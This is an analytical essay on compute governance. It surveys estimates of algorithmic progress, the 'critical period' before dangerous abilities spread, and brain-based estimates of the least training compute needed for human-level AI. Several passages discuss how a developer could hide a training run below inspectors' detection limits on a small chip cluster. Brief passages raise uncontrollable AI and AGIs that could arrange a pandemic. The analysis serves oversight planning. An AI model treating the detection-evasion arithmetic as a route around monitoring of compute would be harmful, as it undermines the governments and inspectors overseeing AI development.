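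The erosion argument is most damaging to compute governance at this point. Governing chips was appealing because they are easier to find, count and withhold than ideas. A regime that must also control ideas loses much of that advantage, and a researcher doesn't need a 40-megawatt power supply to work out a better method. Barnett also sees no clear "points of no return" and expects that governments might recognise one only after passing it, so they would not know how urgently to act. Barnett recommends more modest immediate steps: track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring and start diplomatic talks. These would help keep detection effective but would not slow algorithmic progress.

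### Why the largest spenders may meet new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept that abilities get cheaper but consider this only half of what efficiency does. They adapt an idea from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had applied it to data. In the version for compute, a developer spends *i* dollars on training and obtains a model with performance

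*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips, while *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but a developer who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could have trained a better one.

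The largest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones. Smaller companies follow, and eventually individuals can do the same, but by then the leaders have stronger models. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leaders' discovery of an ability and its wide spread the "critical period". In that time, the leaders can warn governments and use their stronger models to build defences. On this view, a compute threshold aimed at the largest runs remains useful even after an ability has become cheap, because regulators can use it to decide where to look for the next danger.

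The length of the critical period follows from the same formula as the safety margin. If a leader can afford 100 times as much compute as a follower and both use the same methods, the follower matches any ability of the leader's after log 100 / log *g* years. If chip prices stay constant, that is 4.2 years at *g* = 3 and 1.1 years at *g* = 60. Faster algorithmic progress therefore leaves less time for both preparation and detection.

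Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the interval before others catch up. That interval ends immediately if a leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. It is also useful only if the leader notices the danger, and Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

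The reply is fairly strong where the outcome depends on who has the better model. A leader's model can search software for security flaws before weaker models find them, and owners can then fix them. But Tucker and colleagues observe that the net effect on misuse still depends on how quickly people adopt defences, and Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet secured.

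The reply fails where a fixed level of ability is enough to cause catastrophe and attack is easier than defence. If a model can help someone produce a pandemic pathogen, it remains just as dangerous after a leading company trains a better one. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Such tools may not need a large training run. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of the detection floor assumed above. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which would work however little compute the model needed.

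AI that nobody can control poses a similar problem, because its developer cannot safely use it for defence. A careful leading developer might decide not to build such a system, but the access effect would still bring it within reach of less careful developers. Pilz and colleagues think a voluntary pause would work only while few developers could build the dangerous model. A long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they are not confident that even these measures would be enough.

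## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability has fallen

How fast the safety margin shrinks depends on *g*, the factor by which better methods cut the required compute each year. Researchers have mostly estimated *g* by comparing how much compute earlier and later released models used to reach the same performance. This shows what happened at the frontier, but not why. A smaller group has run experiments that can show why, by training small models with and without particular improvements, but so far these models have been thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

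Both groups use the same unit, compute-equivalent gain. If a new method using *F*/*m* operations performs as well as an old method using *F*, the new method's gain is *m*.

### Estimates from released models

In the best-known analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given prediction error fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and his co-authors collected results for hundreds of language models from that period and fitted an equation linking each model's error to its parameters, training data and release date. Growth in compute still improved performance more than better methods did.

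Budgets grew while methods improved in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. The equation also wrongly assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

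A longer record needs a way to compare models that took different tests, because developers abandon a benchmark once models score close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of ability. They then related a model's ability *A* to its training compute *F*:

*A* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

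Here *k* measures how much a model gains from more compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*) that year. The estimates are 0.168 for *k* and 0.297 for Δ*b*, which give a factor of about six.

Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. To estimate it, the researchers needed models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had only 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply rates of progress of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. The researchers could not explain the difference. With confidence intervals, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year. Estimating *k* from every model with known training compute gave a rate of 2.7-fold a year, though the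 researchers expect that method to understate progress.

As a check, they also compared models directly. Within each narrow band of ability, they found the first model and fitted a line through the later models that reached the band with less compute than any before. Rates in ten bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. Each band has so few models that a single pair can produce an implausible rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, a pace that would compound to a 240-million-fold improvement over a year.

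Ho, Denain and colleagues consider this direct method less reliable, but Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, prefers it because it uses more models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median fall in the computing power needed, across 12 levels of the index, was 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

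The higher number depends heavily on one level of the index, where the trend was 30,000-fold a year. Scher chose the weights by judgement, and leaving out that level while keeping the other weights lowers the average to about 25-fold. The trend at that level starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but not because someone had invented a much better method that week. When a commenter objected to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, Scher removed both, and the average dropped to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold.

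Other biases affect the median too. The method always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, so underestimates can set the trend, while overestimates usually have no effect. Some newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Scher also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, which lets developers replace training compute with inference compute. Scher's overall guess is that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

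Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviewed all of this work and guessed that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, counting training after pretraining, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. Ho said the guess might change from day to day. A simple comparison implies a slower fall of twofold to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a test of general knowledge.

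| Estimate | Period or basis | Compute falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, equation | 12 Llama models for *k* | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Ten bands of ability | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57 | 2–30,000 |
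| Ho, overall judgement | Review of earlier estimates | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are of different kinds. Some are confidence intervals, some are the spread between levels of ability, and Ho's is a personal judgement.

The low end of the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites is for pretraining in the decade before 2023, and the high end is a weighted average for the following two years. The two ends also measure different things. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier, meaning how much improved methods help the leaders advance, from "catch-up", meaning how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. The main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues excludes models known to have been trained on such outputs, while Scher includes them.

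The catch-up rate is the relevant one for the safety margin, since the worry is that someone will reproduce a dangerous ability in a smaller run. Threefold is probably too low for recent years, as even the commenter who objected to Scher's method agreed. The case for sixtyfold is weak. About tenfold fits the evidence best, but the true figure could plausibly be several times higher or lower. All of these estimates rest on models from before 2026, and OpenAI's record of its own pretraining loss points to a speed-up that year.

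### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho finds the high rates hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They used ablation, swapping individual components of a small modern transformer for alternatives to see how much each contributed. The components included the mathematical functions between layers, the method of representing word order, and the procedure for adjusting parameters. After each swap, they measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components changed the compute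 needed by less than a factor of two.

They also tested the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes they did not test, such as sparse models and better data, bring the total to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is about 290 times as large.

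Gundlach and colleagues' next experiments suggested that much of the gap comes from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with compute. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers calculate that the factor was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Improvements to the transformer since 2017, by contrast, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

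They identify one other gain that grows with scale, which came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and others advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones.

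For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

That is about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gain comes from the two changes whose value depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped companies with large budgets far more than small developers. At small scale, the total gain was less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If *g* were 1.5, a hundredfold safety margin would last about 11 years, compared with 4.2 years if *g* were 3.

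This would help compute governance a great deal, but the "small" training runs in these experiments are very small. At 10^16 FLOP, where the gains are modest, a single H100 would finish training in under half a minute. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP, which 290 chips could do in 100 days, takes about 75 times as much computing as the 2023 run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold gain. A developer hiding just below a detection limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore already have the full benefit of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

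Future improvements could cause fewer problems for inspectors than past ones. Suppose a new method beats the old one only in runs above 10^25 FLOP. It might greatly reduce the compute needed for an ability that used to take 10^26 FLOP, but never to below 10^25, because at that size both methods produce equally capable models. Scale-dependent progress protects the safety margin only if the gains begin above the size of run that inspectors can detect. The transformer's advantage was already visible at 10^15 FLOP, so it offers no such protection.

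Scale also affects who can discover new methods. If an improvement looks unimpressive in a small run, a researcher without a large cluster may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. This is more hopeful than the earlier finding that compute caps alone would probably not slow it dramatically. But once a large company has found and published a method, others can use it without repeating the search.

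This evidence is suggestive at best. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the headline figure extrapolates their trend to 100,000 times more compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result, and an earlier version of the paper put the figure at 6,930. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

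Some evidence suggests faster progress at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model tiny by today's standards.

Gundlach and colleagues raise a further problem with projecting these rates forward. If developers stopped inventing new methods and only trained ever larger sparse transformers, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, but would stay at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. The compute needed to match a current model could therefore stop falling even if the historical rate was high.

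### Better data

Ho notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, so scale cannot explain all of the progress. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP is consistent with this. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause, and credits Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) with the best case for it. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, adjust the mix of subjects and add synthetic examples of the tasks they care about. Millidge points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labelled data, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

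Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by separating improvements in model design from improvements in data. For model design, they moved from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with most of the innovations of the intervening years. For data, they moved from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to collections such as UltraFineWeb, where a trained classifier picks text likely to improve a model. Data accounted for more of the progress, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. The size of data's effect is unsettled. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

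If data drives much of the progress, small developers benefit more than the scale-dependence results suggest, because anyone can download a public dataset that its maker has already filtered well. Some of the apparent saving in compute also appears only because researchers usually don't count a teacher model's compute, as with DeepSeek-V3's reported cost.

### Learning more from less text

Researchers have also tried to improve sample efficiency directly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They asked because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

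Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by commercial standards. Repeating the text or enlarging the model helped at first, but eventually the models memorised the text and their predictions on new passages got worse. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training. For their largest models, the best setting was 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model. They estimate that the full method needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one to reach the same error.

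That figure is a limit that the recipe approaches as the models grow in size and number, so it assumes unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues compressed a group of eight models into one and kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. The compressed model takes less compute to run than the group, but the developer still has to train all eight first.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants have unlimited text and fixed hardware, and try to train a small model to a set error as fast as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell through a mixture of machine-learning changes and engineering, such as loading the next batch of data while the chips are still working. This engineering saves time by keeping the chips busy, without necessarily reducing the number of operations, so a falling record can overstate how much the required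 compute has fallen.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest to reach the lowest error using 100 million training tokens and unlimited computing power. By March 2026, a group of models with a combined 18 billion parameters had performed as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency.

The gain required much more compute. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on a billion tokens would have 50 million parameters and, by the rule of thumb, need 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The Slowrun group of models would need 36 times as much even if each were trained on the text only once, and entrants normally make many passes through it. A later method raised the gain in sample efficiency to almost 13-fold. It also took only about 56 passes to match a strong group of models that had used 256, so the extra compute needed is falling too.

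Learning methods of this kind use more compute, so they do not help anyone hide a training run. A method that saved both data and compute would threaten compute governance, but none of these experiments has produced one.

### The price of training and the price of running

Estimates of algorithmic progress are easy to confuse with figures for the falling price of AI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a finished model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This happens to be close to Ho's tenfold estimate for training compute, but the two rates could diverge.

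Estimates of how fast the price of running a model has fallen depend heavily on what is measured. Scher found that the price per token at a given level of ability fell about 82-fold a year, again using a weighted average. But reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer, so the price per token doesn't capture the full change in the cost of an answer. A separate study by Gundlach and others, which Scher cites, measured the cost of completing whole benchmarks and found that it fell fivefold to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

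That threefold figure matches the old estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence. It attributes the fall in running costs mostly to developers getting better at distilling large models into small ones. Distillation still requires someone to train the large model first.

The cost of training a model and the cost of running it can even move in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want a model to be cheap to run may train it on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. They spend more on training so that a smaller model will do. In Scher's example of the reverse, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to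 use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were far longer. An inspector looking for training runs would have had a much smaller one to find for this model.

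## What human learning implies about the least computing power needed

Past rates of algorithmic progress do not show how far the compute needed for a given ability could eventually fall, but the human brain offers a clue. It learns language, science and engineering from a few decades of experience on about 20 watts, so efficient learning is possible. The computing a brain does as a person grows up should therefore be enough to produce a human-level mind, if someone finds the right algorithm.

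### How much computing a brain does

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computing speed needed to match the brain at any mental task, giving most weight to one that starts from the signals passing between brain cells.

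Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send each other electrical pulses known as spikes. A spike reaches the next neuron through a junction called a synapse and changes how likely that neuron is to fire. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. This gives

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

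The simplest models of a spike's effect take about one floating-point operation (FLOP). Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated, which brings the range to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Modelling when the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons fire takes a similar amount. Carlsmith assumes that modelling the changes by which the brain learns fits within the same range, but considers this a significant source of uncertainty.

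Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. At the training speed assumed earlier, two or three H100 chips can do 10^15 operations a second. Carlsmith's other methods are less precise. For example, scaling up from different computer models of the retina gives estimates from 10^12 to 10^20.

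These are all estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the same work, compares making such estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

### From a second of thought to a lifetime of learning

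Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned Carlsmith's figure into an estimate of training compute. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, assumed that a person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's full range for the brain's speed gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what each total would mean for a machine that learned as efficiently as a brain. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow at most sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities.

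| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 32 years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 18 days |
| 10^14 | 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 6 months |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 5 years |
| 10^16 | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 50 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 500 years |

Together, 16 H100s do 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second, so 10^24 FLOP would take them about five years. A developer would probably not wait that long, but 80 chips would finish in one year and are much easier to hide than 29,000. If the brain's speed is nearer the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a developer could train such a machine within the 16-chip limit in weeks or months. If it is at the top, the run would be as large as today's frontier runs, and inspectors could expect to find it.

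Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth. Cotra thought 10^24 FLOP was too low and set the median for this "lifetime anchor" a thousand times higher, at 10^27, partly because machine learning already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Human technologies also tend to cost much more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Even with this higher median, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about a 5 percent chance of being the right guide.

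Cotra's "evolution anchor" also counts the computing that went into designing the brain. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra guessed that over this time there were typically 10^21 creatures alive, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which does about 10^4 operations a second:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's estimate of the computing done by evolution is 10^17 times as much as a single lifetime. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that it may be far too low, because it covers only animals' neurons, and a developer repeating the process would also have to simulate the complicated environment in which evolution tested them. But Cotra saw ways to do better than evolution, such as using smaller populations and clearer tests of success. On a similar estimate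 of evolution's computing, AlphaStar's entire training run was equivalent to less than one second of evolution.

Cotra gave more weight to estimates between these two anchors. These were for a model that does about ten times as much computing per second as a brain, trained according to the scaling laws of the time, and their medians ran from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. They now look too high for much useful work, since by 2026 developers were building highly capable models with around 10^26 FLOP or less. Cotra argued against the lifetime anchor partly because companies could already afford runs of roughly that size and had not produced transformative AI. That was good evidence about the methods of 2020, but it is weak evidence about what a better algorithm could do with the same compute.

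### The gap in data and the gap in compute

People learn from far less language than models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a contest to train language models on the amount of language a child might encounter. Its organisers cite research showing that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. Patel estimates that a person has heard or read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

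The gap is therefore about 100,000-fold or more. It was smaller for GPT-3, which Frank (2023) says was trained on 5 × 10^11 tokens, about 5,000 times a 12-year-old's 100 million words. Developers have since made models much more capable, partly by training them on more text.

The gap in compute is much smaller. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about a hundred times as much as the central estimate for a human lifetime, because the brain does far more computing for each word it hears. A model with one trillion parameters uses about 6 × 10^12 operations to learn from one token. By age 12, a child whose brain works at 10^15 FLOP per second has used about 4 × 10^23 operations and heard at most 100 million words, or about 4 × 10^15 operations per word. That is more than 600 times as much as the model uses per token, though most of it goes to seeing, moving and other activities.

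On Carlsmith's central figure, human-like learning would shrink training runs about a hundredfold, far less than the hundred-thousandfold that the difference in data alone might suggest. Across the full range, the reduction could be anything from ten-thousandfold to none. In a discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* on an online forum used by AI safety researchers, one commenter compared only the brain's language areas with GPT-3. The commenter put a lifetime's computing in those areas at about 10^22 FLOP, against 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. The gap is only thirtyfold, and the commenter suspected that the brain trades some compute efficiency for the ability to learn from less data.

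Results from the BabyLM contest cannot settle how much compute a brain-like learner would need. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the contest's standard tracks limit entrants to 10 or 100 million words and ten passes through them, but do not limit compute. So an entry can win by using much more compute on the same text, as the winning methods in the Slowrun did.

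Even a hundredfold reduction in the computing power needed would be a serious problem for inspectors, because it would eliminate a safety margin that runs from 10^26 FLOP down to 10^24. Ordinary algorithmic progress could eliminate the same margin within a few years, without anyone copying the brain.

### Byrnes's case for very small training runs

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI modelled on the brain, thinks the requirement is far below 10^24 FLOP. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run artificial general intelligence (AGI), once researchers had spent about three years improving a working design. By AGI he means a system as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do about 8.3 × 10^13 operations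 a second.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method but favours the low end at each step. He estimates 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses a second and thinks one operation per spike is enough. He would then divide the total by something like 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation would take thousands of times as long. Byrnes admits he gives no justification for the factor of 100. He settles on 10^14 FLOP per second as a conservative upper limit.

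Training would also take little computing power if machines learned as people do. By the time someone is a competent 20-year-old engineer, their brain has done about 20 times as much computing as it does in a year of work. An estimate that Byrnes attributes to Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from language models, puts the equivalent ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. But if the human ratio applied to AGI and a gaming PC could run it, people could also train it on hardware that nobody can trace.

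In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that a future kind of AI will need a thousand times less training compute than GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, near the bottom of the range for a human lifetime. He expects researchers to train it on ten or so H100s, perhaps in a couple of weeks. At the speed assumed here, ten H100s would take about two months to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a two-week run would have to use about a quarter of that compute.

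If Byrnes is right, compute governance can do little. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train an AGI once the method is known, and calls a cluster of ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He thinks governments would be only slightly better off if they knew where every giant data centre was and what it was running. He doesn't think the problem would be solved even if training took a lot of compute, because he expects the parameters of a finished AGI to leak sooner or later, and adapting them would take far less compute than training from scratch.

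The weakest part of the case is that it depends on an algorithm nobody has found. Byrnes accepts that neuroscientists don't know how the cortex works, and in 2025 he guessed the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away. He also believes language models will never become AGI in his sense. His estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't depend on that prediction, though, and a better learning method could be dangerous even if language models kept improving.

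People also disagree about whether arithmetic is the right thing to count. Replying to Byrnes's 2023 post, a computer engineer who works on AI chips calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic for a simulated brain, but that storing its 68 trillion connections would take 68 terabytes of memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, this would require 850 H100s, not counting the extra memory used in training.

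Byrnes replied that efficient software would not need to copy every connection. He had estimated that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes of information, and later raised this to 100 after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. Sixteen H100s hold about 1,280 gigabytes, which is more than enough on Byrnes's estimate but about a fiftieth of what the engineer thought necessary. The five-year figure for 16 chips therefore assumes that a brain-like learner can store what it knows much more compactly than the brain does.

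### Why the requirement could be higher

A newborn brain is already adapted to the world. Cotra suggests that babies may have built-in expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to acquire in some other way. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) gives this as a main reason people need so little data. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and others, who changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. Players finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the altered one. In the original, they had relied on knowledge they brought to the game, some of it inherited and some learned since birth.

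The lifetime estimate counts the brain's computing from birth, so it leaves out only what people inherit. That inheritance has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, far less than the parameters of a large language model. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the important parts by trial and error. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find, and evolution took an enormous number of attempts to find this one. Inherited knowledge also seems to explain models' slow start better than it explains why, once trained, they still need many more examples than an educated person to learn something new.

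Word counts also leave out almost everything a child sees, hears and touches. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that this experience, converted into tokens, could equal or exceed the training data of a frontier model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds such comparisons unconvincing because so much sensory input is redundant. Byrnes points out that people who are born blind, or who are deaf and blind, are generally as capable as anyone else, even though vision supplies most of the brain's sensory data.

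This dispute affects the data gap much more than the compute estimate. Carlsmith's figure covers the whole brain, including the parts that process sight and sound, so counting more sensory data does not raise the 10^24 FLOP estimate. But a developer might need extra compute to simulate a world for the machine to learn in. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the plausible ways to match human sample efficiency, such as letting a model practise in an imagined environment, would take more compute than frontier systems now use.

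A machine equal to one ordinary adult might not be very dangerous. Few people could cause a catastrophe alone, and a language model trained on trillions of tokens knows about far more subjects than any person does. Byrnes replies that the ability to work out something new matters more than stored knowledge. He thinks one or a few AGIs could probably arrange a pandemic, but he is describing AGIs as capable as von Neumann, who was far more capable than an ordinary adult.

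Going well beyond human ability could take much more compute. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. Multiplying the lifetime estimate by the same factor gives 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of today's frontier runs. One board game is weak evidence for science or persuasion, but it illustrates how a human-level system could need little compute even if a strongly superhuman one needs a lot.

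A developer could also make a human-level system more dangerous by running many copies, but each copy would need computing power. If each takes 10^15 FLOP per second, 16 H100s can run six at human speed. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, could run about 600,000. A small hidden cluster might therefore be enough to train such a system but not to run many copies of it.

Finding the algorithm would almost certainly take much more compute than using it once. Leading developers already use more compute on experiments and dead ends than on their final training runs, and the search for an entirely new method could involve many more failures. The same commenter expects early versions of a brain-like method to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If the brain uses 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, those versions would need training runs of 10^27 FLOP. The commenter predicts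 that someone with a very large cluster would use such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could make the discovery instead, because researchers do many more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. In 2025 he compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had long sought, to show that even a simple idea can take a long time to find. He also expected language models to be only ordinary research tools in the search. If the method became public, others would need only enough compute for their own run, whatever the discovery had required, though how suddenly this would happen is a separate dispute.

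### Why the requirement could be lower

The brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible. Carlsmith notes that it had to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and grow from a limited genome, and that evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Many neurons also do similar work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Overall, he finds the arguments for a figure below his range more convincing than those for a figure above it.

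Byrnes expects only modest savings from leaving out functions such as smell, perhaps a factor of two. He sees more potential in the differences between neurons and chips. He believes the cerebellum exists largely to make up for how slowly signals travel between neurons. Electronic signals are much faster, so a machine might not need an equivalent.

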